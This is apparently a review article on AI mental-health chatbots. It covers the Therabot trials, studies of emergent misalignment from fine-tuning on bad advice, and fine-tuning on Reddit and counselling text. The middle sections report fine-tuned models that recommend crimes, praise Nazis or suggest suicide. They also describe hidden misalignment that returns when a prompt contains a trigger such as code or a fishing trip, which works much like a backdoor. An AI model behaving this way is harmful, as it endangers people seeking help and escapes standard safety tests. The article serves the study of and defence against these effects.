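The new dialogues also differed from the videos in several ways. They were written rather than spoken, and they dealt with problems the team had chosen. The replies were meant to work without a face or tone of voice, and a second expert had checked them. Any of these differences could have mattered more than the writers' expertise, which the therapists on video presumably had too.

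The pass rates come from the developers, and the wording of the standard varies. The lower figure is for replies that were "personalized and acceptable", while the higher one is for personalized replies with evidence-based content or, in Dartmouth's version, replies consistent with best practice. Jacobson doesn't report how many replies the team rated or whether the raters knew which version had produced them. There is no pass rate for the forum version. Generous marking alone probably doesn't explain such a large change, but the change can't be used to measure what expert text adds.

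Patients also did not use the model that scored 9 in 10. Jacobson told Hepburn that the trial ran on fine-tuned versions of Falcon and Llama 2, two open models released in 2023. The team kept the dialogues and changed the underlying model. Jacobson says this keeps Therabot's behaviour fairly consistent while newer models make it more capable. If so, that is further evidence that the dialogues shape how it talks, although Jacobson offered no figures to support the claim.

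Valley News, however, reports Heinz as saying that the team trained its own model from scratch. Jacobson's account is more specific about the trial, and Heinz may have been speaking loosely or about a later version. The difference matters because Falcon and Llama 2 had both been trained on huge amounts of public web text before the Dartmouth team fine-tuned them. The team replaced its fine-tuning text, but the models in the trial had probably still been trained on many forum posts.

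The trial can't answer the question either, because it compared Therabot with a waiting list. Every participant who used a chatbot used the version trained on expert dialogues. Their improvement could have come from those dialogues, from abilities Llama 2 already had, from daily prompts to reflect on their mood, or from knowing that a clinical team was looking after them. To separate these causes, researchers could give a second group the same app and supervision, but with an unmodified Llama 2 told to act as a therapist. Giving a group a forum-trained version would be harder to justify because of what the first version said. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) used a design closer to this, with ChatGPT as one of the comparisons.

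Jacobson told Moe that the team chose a waitlist to measure the effect against a group receiving no active treatment. That is a sensible place to start, but it tends to make the treatment look more effective. In the report that Awesome Capital reposted, Columbia University psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum wondered how much of the difference reflected the disappointment of being told to wait. He also pointed to the app's novelty and said that people who volunteer for a chatbot study probably already like technology.

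Participants also knew whether they had the app when they rated their own symptoms. The trial's registry record, which Syfrah (2023) reproduces, lists only the outcomes assessor as masked, which does little to reduce bias when patients fill in the questionnaires themselves. Around 27% of participants were receiving other treatment, and The Mental Elf criticises the paper for saying little about this or about how well educated the sample was.

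Some coverage claimed much more than the trial could show. NHPR's *The (artificial intelligence) therapist can see you now* (2025) reported that properly trained bots can deliver therapy at least as effectively as human clinicians. Jacobson has encouraged that claim by likening the results to those of the best outpatient therapy, but the trial assigned no participants to a human therapist, so his comparison relies on other studies of other patients. He was more careful about competing products, saying in The Dartmouth's *Q&A with Geisel professor and AI therapy researcher Nicholas Jacobson* (2025) that the results don't carry over to other chatbots.

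### Therabot in 2026

Seven years after the project began, the public still can't use Therabot. Valley News reported in August 2026 that it was available only in approved research studies and that Heinz could not say when, or whether, it would reach the market. Downloadable apps with the same name have no connection with Dartmouth. Jacobson told Moe in 2025 that releasing it then would not be judicious and that the team wanted a larger trial first.

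In the same year, Jacobson said the team planned to compare Therabot directly with human therapists and hoped to get clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration. Heinz now doubts the agency will ever approve Therabot, because the agency's procedures suit products that stay the same and the team expects to keep changing Therabot.

The developers also have a commercial interest in the outcome. Dartmouth News' *Brian Pogue and Nick Jacobson to Receive Innovation Awards* (2026) credits Jacobson with helping to license the technology and find funding for Therabot Labs, a company he co-founded with Heinz. In a July essay in *Science*, quoted in Geisel School of Medicine's *The Therabot Will See You Now*, Jacobson predicted a possible "regime change in the field".

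Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that several further trials in clinical settings were then finishing or about to start. One of the later studies tests Therabot-CALM, a version for people with both cannabis use disorder and anxiety or depression. FindATrial's *Using a chatbot to help with anxiety and depression* lists a planned 15 participants, four weeks of use and no comparison group. According to BiotechHunter's *Use of a Generative AI (Gen-AI) Chatbot for Anxiety and Depression*, the study mainly tests whether the app is feasible for these patients, and the researchers expected to finish by the end of 2025. A study of this size and design can show whether people will use the adapted version, but not whether its training text helps them get better.

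The trials have also given Dartmouth thousands of real exchanges between patients and a therapy chatbot, which it didn't have in 2019. Heinz told Valley News that the team has never trained on these exchanges. Training on them would require every participant's consent and careful anonymisation.

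## How much wrong advice damages a model, and does removing it help?

Therabot's developers replaced all of their fine-tuning text, but most developers can't spend years writing dialogues. They have to decide how much wrong advice to tolerate in the answers they already have. The share of wrong advice on a real forum is hard to measure, so researchers have studied this by mixing right and wrong answers in proportions they choose.

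### From 10% to 90% correct

*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples about health, law, finance or code. In each set, between 10% and 90% of the answers were correct. The rest were either obviously or subtly wrong, except in code, where all the errors were obvious. An LLM judge then graded each model's answers to new questions on the same subject, from excellent to dangerous. The table shows the results for health.

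| Correct answers in training | Dangerous answers (obvious errors) | Dangerous answers (subtle errors) | Excellent answers (obvious errors) | Excellent answers (subtle errors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 78% | 8% | 8% |
| 25% | 52% | 20% | 14% | 24% |
| 50% | 7% | 0% | 32% | 40% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 44% | 48% |
| 90% | 0% | 0% | 42% | 46% |
| GPT-4o without fine-tuning | 0% | 0% | 92% | 92% |

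The percentages for subtle errors are based on 50 graded answers per model, and the others on about 100. One model trained on mostly obvious errors told a person who couldn't sleep after a course of antibiotics to drink more coffee. Another, trained on mostly subtle errors, told someone with a drooping eyelid, which can be a sign of a neurological disorder, to wait for it to go away and not see a doctor.

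Ouyang and colleagues give two incompatible accounts of what happens when 10% to 25% of the data is wrong. They write in the abstract that such amounts "dramatically degrade domain performance", but in the results section they call the effects insignificant. The health figures partly support both accounts. No health model trained on at least 75% correct data gave a poor or dangerous answer, but fewer than half of the answers were excellent, compared with 92% for GPT-4o before fine-tuning.

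That drop may have little to do with the errors. Ouyang and colleagues plot the original GPT-4o as the point for 100% correct data, although it had no fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned on 6,000 entirely correct answers might have lost just as much, for example if those answers were plainer than the ones GPT-4o normally writes. The health models trained on 10% wrong data also did no better than those trained on 25%, which would be odd if the errors caused the drop.

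The absence of dangerous answers is only partly reassuring. Ouyang and colleagues tested every model at temperature 0, which would miss bad advice that a model might give 30% of the time at temperature 1. GPT-4o's earlier training had also covered a good deal of medicine, so a weaker model might need more correct examples to stay safe.

### How bad advice spreads to other subjects

Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as wrong answers in one subject, can make it behave harmfully in many others. This effect is called *emergent misalignment*. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues describe how Betley's group discovered it in 2025 after fine-tuning a model to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

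Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that ordinary bad advice has the same effect. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one for each question. They then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set and asked each copy 44 test questions. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

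When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Models trained on the correct answers didn't change in this way. But about 23% of the test questions were about health, so a model trained on bad health advice could fail some of them just by repeating what it had learned.

On average, subtly wrong advice did slightly more harm than obviously wrong advice. The obviously wrong answers were often cartoonish, such as telling someone never to see a doctor, and models trained on them gave more absurd or satirical replies. Wang and colleagues classed those replies as incoherent rather than misaligned, which may account for some of the difference. Ouyang and colleagues found a larger gap in the same direction. When 90% of the training answers were subtly wrong, their judge rated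 38.9% of the finance model's replies to unrelated questions as evil, and 46.5% of the law model's. With obvious errors, the figures were 22.5% and 29.7%. The paper's health figures for this test are identical to the finance ones, evidently by mistake, so they are unusable.

For a developer, the ranking is unwelcome because subtle errors are also the ones that a quick check is most likely to miss.

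Wang and colleagues attribute the spread to a *persona*, a simulated character with consistent traits. They compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. From the features that had become more active, they picked out those that changed the model's behaviour when artificially strengthened or weakened. The one with the largest effect responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed such answers.

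On this account, pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of speaker, including some who would give bad advice. Fine-tuning on bad advice makes the model more likely to imitate such a speaker, because doing so lowers the loss efficiently. But that speaker also has other habits, so the model starts recommending bank robbery too. Joshi and colleagues similarly propose that models represent truthful speakers as a type. Several of the other features Wang and colleagues found relate to sarcasm, and these were more active after training on obvious errors. Subtle errors tended to activate a feature for understatement.

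The experiments that strengthened and weakened features are good evidence that the toxic persona plays a part, but they don't settle why the effects of narrow training spread so widely. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes rival explanations based on the intentions that the training examples imply and on the mechanics of training. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compares the internal representations of examples to examine whether the spread could have been predicted from the original model.

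Estimates of how much wrong advice causes harm also differ. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with mixed data, 25% subtly wrong health advice was enough to cause misalignment, while insecure code had to reach 75%. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the data was bad, before any misaligned answers appeared. Ouyang and colleagues found no evil answers in finance or law even when half the data was wrong. However, they covered different subjects, used different graders, and sampled at temperature 0, which would have hidden bad answers that were possible but not the most likely. A safe percentage from one experiment is therefore a poor guide to another dataset.

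The choice of model may matter even more. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of thirteen datasets and scored the change in eight kinds of bad behaviour, where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, and the two newest models changed least. Qwen3.8 may have changed so little partly because the training method left much of its unusual architecture untouched.

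### Deleting bad answers or correcting them

Deleting every wrong answer would remove the problem, but developers usually find only some of them. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) tested whether developers should delete the ones they find or replace them with correct answers.

Epifano fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, on 6,849 examples of bad medical advice and 6,849 ordinary chats. The model then answered each of the 56 open-ended questions in a standard test of emergent misalignment 20 times, at a temperature of 1. An LLM judge classified 28.5% of its coherent answers as misaligned.

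Epifano next chose 10%, 25% or 50% of the bad examples at random. One group of models trained on the set with those examples removed. For another group, a Gemini model rewrote the chosen answers. It was told to be accurate and safe, keep roughly the same length and tone, and give real advice instead of a referral. All models trained for the same number of steps.

| Bad examples deleted or corrected | Misaligned answers after deletion | Misaligned answers after correction |
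|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Each figure is the average of three training runs. The difference between correction and deletion at 10% could be due to chance. At 25%, correction beat deletion by 7.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 13.2), and at 50% by 12.3 points (10.0 to 14.5). Deleting a quarter of the bad examples had no clear effect by itself.

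Correction replaces each bad example it removes with a good one, but that advantage can't fully explain its better results. After Epifano deleted half the bad examples, 3,424 remained in a set of 10,273, or 33%. Correcting a quarter of them left 5,137 in a set of 13,698, or 38%. The model trained on the corrected set gave far fewer misaligned answers, even though that set had a higher share of bad advice.

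A likely reason is that deletion leaves the model with almost no good medical answers to learn from. The remaining chats show it how to behave in general, but nearly every medical question in the training set has a bad answer. Correcting half the bad examples instead gives the model as many good medical answers as bad ones.

Epifano's other comparisons fit this reading. Rewording a tenth of the bad answers without correcting them left 29.6% misaligned, so new wording alone doesn't seem to help. Replacing a quarter of the bad examples with the same number of correct answers to new medical questions left 23.1% misaligned. Over six training runs, this replacement was 3.8 points better than deletion alone and 5.1 points worse than correcting the original answers. Much of the benefit therefore comes from good medical answers in general. Correcting the answers to the original questions may add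 a few more points, though Epifano treats that as unresolved.

Correction also improved the medical advice itself. On 200 questions held back from training, correcting a quarter of the bad answers raised the judged quality by 17.3 points out of 100, and deleting them raised it by 4.5. Correction also beat deletion for a second model, Gemma 4 12B, by 5.1 percentage points on misalignment, and for bad financial advice, where the gap was 14.9 points.

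Most of these models had a very small set of trainable parameters added to a single layer. Full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's parameters, might give different results.

#### What multiple-choice tests missed

Developers of medical models often report scores on multiple-choice exams. Epifano tested the original model and seventeen fine-tuned versions on several of these. On MedQA, which uses questions in the style of medical licensing exams, no fine-tuned version's score differed from the original's by more than 0.31 percentage points. But on the held-back questions, a second LLM judge scored the original model's written advice at 93 out of 100 and advice from the models trained on the uncorrected data at 36 to 40.

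The models could still pick the right answer from a list, but they gave bad advice when they wrote their own answers. The chess model Maia-2 showed a similar gap between knowledge and performance. An exam score can therefore confirm that a support model has medical knowledge, but not that it will pass that knowledge on to users.

#### Repairing a model that has already learned bad advice

Some developers discover the problem only after training. Epifano took the models that gave misaligned answers 28.5% of the time and trained them for another 107 steps on 1,712 examples. Corrected versions of the original bad answers lowered the rate to 2.4%, and correct answers to other medical questions lowered it to 2.5%. Ordinary chat data lowered it only to 14.9%.

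Wang and colleagues had reported an equally quick repair. After a few dozen training steps on correct health advice, a model previously trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.5% of the time. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts doubt on such findings. In its experiments, a handful of good examples also seemed to repair a model almost at once, but this was largely an effect of answer length. Once the lengths matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and repair. Epifano chose ordinary chats that matched the corrected answers in length, so length is unlikely to explain why the corrections worked better. But Epifano didn't test whether the repair would survive further training, and the repaired models' medical advice remained 10 to 13 points worse than the original model's.

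#### Habits that deletion leaves in place

Deleting training examples can also fail to remove habits milder than giving bad medical advice. In a July 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Rosser and Lee report that they removed the examples most responsible for various habits of OLMo, an open model, and retrained the model. This had very little effect on most of the habits, including the tendency to tell users "your feelings are valid", a phrase that a support model could easily overuse.

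Epifano relays the hypothesis that such training brings out a habit the model already has, instead of teaching it a new one. If so, many other examples could bring out the habit just as well, and a developer would have to show the model a different way of responding. The hypothesis may not apply to seriously bad advice, since the same filtering methods did remove emergent misalignment when the training data mixed risky financial advice with chat.

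### Which bad examples matter most?

If correcting answers is expensive, a developer will want to start with the worst. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, looked for them with *training-data attribution*, which estimates how much a single training example contributes to a model's behaviour. They used this formula:

$$\frac{d\phi}{dw_m} = -\nabla_\theta \phi(\theta^*)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta^*, z_m)$$

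Here $\phi$ measures how much the model gives harmful answers. The example $z_m$ has training weight $w_m$ and loss $\ell$. The trained model's parameters are $\theta^*$, and $H$ describes how the total loss curves around them. The term $-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta \ell$ estimates how the parameters would shift if the example counted for slightly more, and $\nabla_\theta \phi$ converts that shift into a change in behaviour. An example scores high if learning from it also pushes the model towards harmful answers elsewhere. Calculating $H$ exactly takes too much compute for a language model, so the researchers used approximations.

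One study tested influence scores for training examples by retraining OLMo 3 7B without selected examples. After training on 5,900 pieces of wrong career advice, the model gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed this rate. Removing the most influential 20% lowered it to about 40%, while removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. Some bad examples evidently dilute the effect of worse ones, so deleting examples carelessly can make a model more harmful.

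A small number of examples can cause most of the damage. Training on the worst 5%, about 300 examples, produced misalignment rates of up to 60%, compared with about 20% for the least influential 5%. Even a random 5% led to slightly more misalignment than the full set. A few hundred similar pieces of bad advice might therefore matter in a forum dataset with tens of thousands of answers, although the model here was trained only on the selected examples.

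Paulo and colleagues had less success explaining what makes an example influential. Overconfident and clearly wrong advice tended to score higher for influence, but the link was only moderate. Choosing examples by these qualities changed the misalignment rate less than choosing them by influence. The invented peer's "Push through, it was gone in two weeks" would rank high for confidence, whereas "I think it got easier after a while, but I'm not sure" would not.

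Different models also responded to different examples. For car advice, the correlation between two models' rankings of the examples was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, and for career and education advice it was sometimes negative. Rankings from two runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Developers therefore can't expect one published list of the worst examples in a popular dataset to work for every model.

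Attribution worked less well for Epifano. The best method's scores correlated at 0.87 with the measured effects of deleting the ten groups of examples used to develop it, but at −0.05 for twenty new groups. This was a hard test because the new groups were random and contained similar amounts of bad advice, whereas Paulo and colleagues compared examples from different parts of the ranking. Also, almost all the misaligned answers Epifano tried to trace were replies to a single question about gender roles.

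Epifano found that an LLM judge, which rated how harmful each answer was, was a simpler and better way to choose which answers to correct than attribution. Correcting the 685 answers the judge rated worst left 22.3% of the model's replies misaligned, compared with 25.1% for the 685 that attribution ranked highest. The judge's ratings cost a few dollars, while attribution took about twelve hours on a high-end processor and selected 159 harmless examples.

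That result comes from deliberately wrong medical advice. The LLM judges' failures in CounselBench suggest that a judge able to detect a dangerous instruction may still miss a dismissive reply to someone who is suicidal.

### Why ordinary chat seemed to solve the problem

Mixing ordinary chat into the training data would take much less work than correcting answers, and one experiment suggests it could be effective. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take risks in extreme sports. Half of each training set was ordinary chat. Of the six resulting models, only Qwen3-8B trained on financial advice showed much emergent misalignment, at 18%. The researchers concluded that the chat had suppressed the misalignment.

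Epifano mixed medical advice from the same collection with the same proportion of chat from the same source, and got 28.5%. But the models were different, and Domingues and colleagues found that models vary greatly in how easily they become misaligned. Epifano also followed a training recipe that other researchers had designed to produce misalignment. Karvonen and colleagues asked only ten questions, because they needed misaligned models mainly to test a tool for interpreting a model's internal activity.

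How much damage a test detects depends heavily on its questions. Domingues and colleagues compared a standard set of eight questions with their own 3,202 test items. Eight models trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of zero on the standard questions, but the larger test showed an increase in discrimination. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on the standard questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on a 0-to-1 scale in at least one kind of bad behaviour.

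Adding helpful chat to the training data can also hide misalignment without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and helpful chat. On standard questions, less than 0.4% of the models' answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. But when the researchers asked for answers formatted as Python code, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. The request for code resembled the insecure part of the training data and brought back the behaviour learned there.

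A second experiment is closer to forum advice because the good and bad examples had the same form. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest normal. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. Training on good chat afterwards didn't reliably help either. Even after training on 10,000 benign examples, a model that had learned insecure code could still misbehave when prompted with code.

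The equivalent cue for a support model would be a message that resembles the posts that drew bad advice. If most of the bad answers in the training data were about stopping medication, the model could pass a general safety test and still give bad advice to a woman who writes about her antidepressant. Developers can check for this by testing the model on real forum questions, especially on topics where they suspect the answers are worst. Epifano acknowledges not testing for this kind of hidden misalignment, so some of the improvement from correction could also be superficial.

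### Is amateur advice as harmful?

The bad advice in most of these experiments was very different from what people write on forums. A language model wrote it on request, and every answer in the bad set was meant to be wrong. Amateur advice is mostly well meant and often partly right, and its errors range from isolated mistakes to common myths.

Wang and colleagues tested for the effect by training models on text written by people, including 5,039 poor answers to maths questions and 6,000 pieces of insecure code from public software. These models were only slightly more misaligned than models trained on good human-written text, and not consistently so. The toxic persona feature was not very active. Among models that stayed coherent, less than 1% of answers were misaligned for every dataset.

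This is the best available evidence that ordinary human error doesn't produce the dramatic malice seen with machine-written advice. But it comes from maths, code, and general questions and answers whose flaws were mostly things like missing context. None of it tests kind, confident but mistaken advice to a person in distress. Wang and colleagues also don't rule out that some human-written data could cause true emergent misalignment.

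The persona account suggests why good intentions might matter. A model trained on deliberately harmful advice learns to imitate someone who would give it, and such a person might well recommend robbing a bank. Someone who writes "Same thing happened to me, push through" is friendly but wrong. A model that learned to imitate this person would probably not turn malicious, but it might also give reassuring and unsafe advice about chest pain or a child's fever. That would be dangerous, and a test for malicious intent could miss it. Wang and colleagues found an understatement feature after training on subtle errors, which is slight evidence for this kind of spread, but nobody has tested for it with peer advice.

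Training on human-written text also made GPT-4o somewhat incoherent after only five to ten steps, whether the text was good or bad. Models were less incoherent and less misaligned when GPT-4o had very lightly rewritten the human answers before training. Wang and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from training a model to imitate text unlike its own.

Epifano's results suggest the same. In one comparison, Epifano deleted a quarter of the bad medical examples and added accepted human answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, on subjects such as bicycles and pets. With this data, 26.3% of the model's replies were misaligned, about the same as with deletion alone. When a language model rewrote the added answers, the rate fell to 21.8%. Telling the rewriter to be especially careful and avoid harm made no measurable difference. Part of the benefit of "corrected"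 data may therefore come from the familiar style of machine-written text, and a developer who hired people to write corrections might see less improvement in this score.

Wang and colleagues also tested an internal version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every request. Before further fine-tuning, 7% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned, and about half of those recommended suicide to someone who had asked about an ordinary problem. Fine-tuning on harmless human-written text raised that rate to as much as three times its original level. The public version of GPT-4o didn't have this problem, but a developer who builds a support model on an open model with little safety training can't assume that fine-tuning on well-meant forum answers will leave it as safe as it was.

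Finally, a forum's bad advice is probably spread unevenly across topics. If 5% of the answers in a dataset were dangerous, but most of those concerned coming off medication, the dataset's average quality would look high. On that topic, however, the model would be trained on something like the mostly wrong datasets that did so much damage in Ouyang and colleagues' experiments, and deleting some of the bad answers would still leave few good ones. A developer would do better to measure quality by topic and replace the bad answers about medication with correct ones.

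## Does fine-tuning on peer and counselling text improve a current model?

Most of the text available to developers is better than deliberately wrong answers but worse than carefully corrected ones. Researchers who fine-tune a capable model on ordinary peer or counselling text usually report that it improved. That conclusion depends on how they measure improvement, which may be by similarity to a community's own advice, scores from an LLM judge, or the opinions of people, only some of whom are clinicians. Showing improvement also requires comparing the fine-tuned model with the original, which several studies don't do.

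Most of the models in these studies are small, because small models are cheap to train and their parameters are publicly available. None is nearly as capable as the strongest chatbots people use today.

### Closer to Reddit's advice

Chandra and colleagues compare each model with the same model before fine-tuning. Their dataset, COPES, comes from 55 mental-health communities on Reddit. They removed short and low-scoring comments, duplicates, bot posts, adult content, text in other languages and comments that Reddit marks as controversial. They also required each post to contain a word from a keyword list, but the list includes "day" and "think", so this step can't have removed much. The filtering left 5,536 posts.

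GPT-4.1 then labelled each post as seeking peer support or not. The researchers checked 100 of these labels by hand and disagreed with nine. They dropped posts that didn't seek support or had missing information, which left 4,455, and used 3,118 of those for training.

These filters favour threads that went well. Unanswered posts were part of the reason for the project, but every post in COPES received at least three comments. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to unanswered posts.

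The training answers are also less like Reddit comments than their source suggests. GPT-4.1 merged the comments under instructions to invent no advice, avoid therapy vocabulary and never reveal that it was summarising a thread. It could use "I", and the instructions suggested "I've found that..." as a way to present a commenter's experience as general knowledge, so the merged answers can still contain claims of personal experience.

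The three models were Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, Google's Gemma-4-E4B and Microsoft's MediPhi, a model adapted for medicine. Before training, the score for matching the community's advice was 0.30 for Qwen and 0.32 for Gemma, where 1 would mean that every recommendation had a match. Supervised fine-tuning raised these scores to 0.47 and 0.50. MediPhi's score rose from 0.46 to 0.48, a change that could be due to chance. Adding DPO, with a bad reply written by GPT-4.1 in every pair, changed none of the three scores by more than about 0.01.

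Before fine-tuning, MediPhi scored almost as high as the other two models did afterwards, even though it had not been trained on Reddit threads, apart from any in its pretraining data. After fine-tuning, all three scored between 0.47 and 0.50. Fine-tuning seems to have brought the models to a common level, so those that started lowest gained the most. About half of their recommendations still had no match.

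The gains also varied by community. The table shows how much each model's score changed after supervised fine-tuning, as a percentage of its starting score.

| Communities | Gemma | Qwen | MediPhi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trauma and abuse | +90% | +16% | +28% |
| Psychosis and anxiety | +69% | +57% | +19% |
| Compulsive disorders | +20% | +340% | 0% |
| Coping and therapy | +54% | +85% | +10% |
| Mood disorders | +47% | +52% | −5% |

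Qwen's 340% gain probably reflects a very low starting score in a group of only four communities. Gemma gained most on trauma and abuse, where Qwen gained least. MediPhi's answers moved slightly away from the community's advice on mood disorders, a group that includes Reddit's forums for depression and suicidal thoughts. An average over all communities would hide these differences.

Chandra and colleagues also sorted the recommendations into four kinds of coping. For the woman who stopped her antidepressant, calling the prescriber would be problem-focused, taking a hot bath would be emotion-focused, seeing the bad week as a lesson would be meaning-focused, and asking a friend to stay over would be social.

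Before training, Gemma and Qwen mostly gave emotion-focused advice, such as ways to soothe oneself or see the situation differently. Afterwards they gave problem-focused advice, meaning practical steps, more often. The claim in the paper's abstract that training heavily favours problem-focused advice and suppresses emotion-focused advice is too sweeping. On posts about trauma and abuse, emotion-focused advice fell by 20.8% in Gemma's answers but rose by 2.8% in Qwen's and 15.1% in MediPhi's, and it was the most common kind in all three models' answers. Practical advice can also be bad advice, such as "stay off the pills" instead of "ring your prescriber".

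A second measure compared the topics of the answers with those of the reference replies. After DPO, all three models matched these topics less well than before any training, and Gemma's score on trauma posts fell by 32.5%. The answers had shifted towards general themes of support, although their recommendations had moved closer to the community's.

Neither measure tests whether the person who posted would be better off. The main score doesn't seem to penalize leaving out useful advice, and a model could raise it by suggesting things that appear under almost any post, such as talking to a friend. An answer that mainly comforts or tells a story may contain nothing to count. Neither clinicians nor people who had asked for help rated the answers. Chandra and colleagues warn against treating a better score as evidence that a model is safe or effective.

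### Training on upvotes and downvotes

Kim, Ajit and colleagues relied on votes much more directly in *LLUMI* (May 2026). They collected over 310,000 pairs of posts and comments from r/SuicideWatch, Reddit's forum for people with suicidal thoughts, and fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct, an older open model. Part of their aim was privacy, since a charity can run a model of this size on its own computers without sending messages from people in crisis to an outside company.

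The training had three stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning used 42,503 comments, taking up to three of the highest-scoring ones for each post.
2. DPO used 4,390 pairs. In some, a comment from the top 2% by score was the better reply and one from the bottom 15% of the same thread was the worse, with a gap of at least 15 points. In others, a popular comment was the better reply and the model's own answer from the first stage was the worse.
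3. A second round of DPO used 675 pairs based on ratings by paid members of the public. They had rated Reddit comments, replies from the second-stage model and replies from GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model.

This design seems to conflict with Chandra and colleagues' experience that downvoted comments made unreliable bad examples. But Chandra and colleagues had tried to summarise downvoted comments into one bad reply, while Kim and colleagues used single comments and required a wide gap in votes. The gap makes it clearer that readers preferred one comment, but it doesn't show why. A comment near the bottom of a busy thread may have no downvotes and may simply have been posted late. Kim and colleagues didn't check whether their low-scoring comments were worse as support, so their results don't settle the disagreement.

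To evaluate the model, 210 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, scored replies from 1 to 5 on readability, empathy, connection, practical guidance and safety. The raters were not clinicians. The final LLUMI model averaged 4.41 for empathy and 4.49 for safety, while GPT-5-nano averaged 4.34 and 4.59. The original Reddit comments averaged 2.95 for safety. For connection with the poster, the comments averaged 1.94 and LLUMI averaged 4.06.

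The raters judged LLUMI about as good as GPT-5-nano and far better than the comments it had learned from, which is surprising for a model trained to imitate them. The most likely explanation is that it didn't imitate them much. In the first two stages, Kim and colleagues adjusted only a small set of added parameters, in a single pass through the data. On an automatic measure of formality from 0 to 1, the Reddit comments scored 0.53, GPT-5-nano 0.63 and the final LLUMI 0.98. Mistral may well have written warm, tidy, formal replies before the fine-tuning, but nobody rated those replies, so the study can't show that the votes improved them.

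GPT-4.1 also scored LLUMI's answers to the CounselBench questions, giving them 4.74 out of 5 overall, against 4.57 for GPT-4's. Kim and colleagues attribute this to a model "trained purely on community feedback signal", but the final version's last training stage used the paid raters' scores. In many of the pairs based on those scores, the better reply was probably GPT-5-nano's, since the raters had scored its replies well above the Reddit comments. GPT-4.1 also flagged 10% of LLUMI's answers for medical advice, compared with 1% of GPT-4's.

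A second LLUMI model revises a draft written by a forum member. GPT-5-nano wrote the example revisions used to train it, and was instructed, among other things, not to recommend crisis hotlines. This instruction was presumably meant to keep the text sounding like Reddit, but it is risky to train a model meant for a suicide forum on replies that avoid recommending hotlines.

Raters preferred this model's revision to the original comment in 82% of 211 comparisons. But when Kim and colleagues asked whether the revision was consistent with the original, the average ratings out of 5 were 2.89 for content and 2.67 for voice, slightly towards disagreement. They present the tool as a way to strengthen peer support without replacing it, and a person would still decide what to post. However, the original comments averaged 33 words and the revisions 112, so someone who came to the forum to hear from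 another person would be reading mostly a model's words.

### Counselling text helps weak models most

*ChatCounselor* made an early case for fine-tuning on counselling text in 2023. It fine-tuned Vicuna-7B, an open model from that year, on the 8,187 pairs in Psych8k, then used GPT-4 to compare the result with other models on 229 questions. GPT-4 rated the fine-tuned model above the open models of the time, although plain Vicuna came close at giving direct advice. The gains were clearer in reflecting what the client had said and asking for more information. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, was still rated higher, which the paper attributes partly to GPT-4's bias towards long answers full of suggestions. GPT-4 had also written the training answers, so its ratings may have been biased towards its own style.

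The Psych8k model did less well in a later comparison. *MentalChat16K* (Xu, Orzechowski and colleagues, 2025) included it as one of its baselines, and it averaged 6.91 out of 10, below the 7.20 averaged by a later version of Vicuna with no counselling training.

In their main experiment, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned separate versions of seven open models on the synthetic part of their own dataset, which GPT-3.5 wrote, and on its paraphrased sessions between health coaches and carers. The models then answered 200 questions from Reddit and another mental-health forum. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro scored the answers on seven qualities, including empathy, safety and active listening. The table shows the average of all these scores.

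| Model | Before | After synthetic text | After coaching sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 | 4.02 | 7.87 | 7.66 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 5.55 | 8.04 | 7.79 |
| Mistral | 6.32 | 7.92 | 7.78 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 6.74 | 8.03 | 7.77 |
| Vicuna | 7.20 | 7.85 | 7.80 |
| Zephyr | 7.63 | 7.89 | 7.80 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 7.99 | 8.04 | 7.76 |

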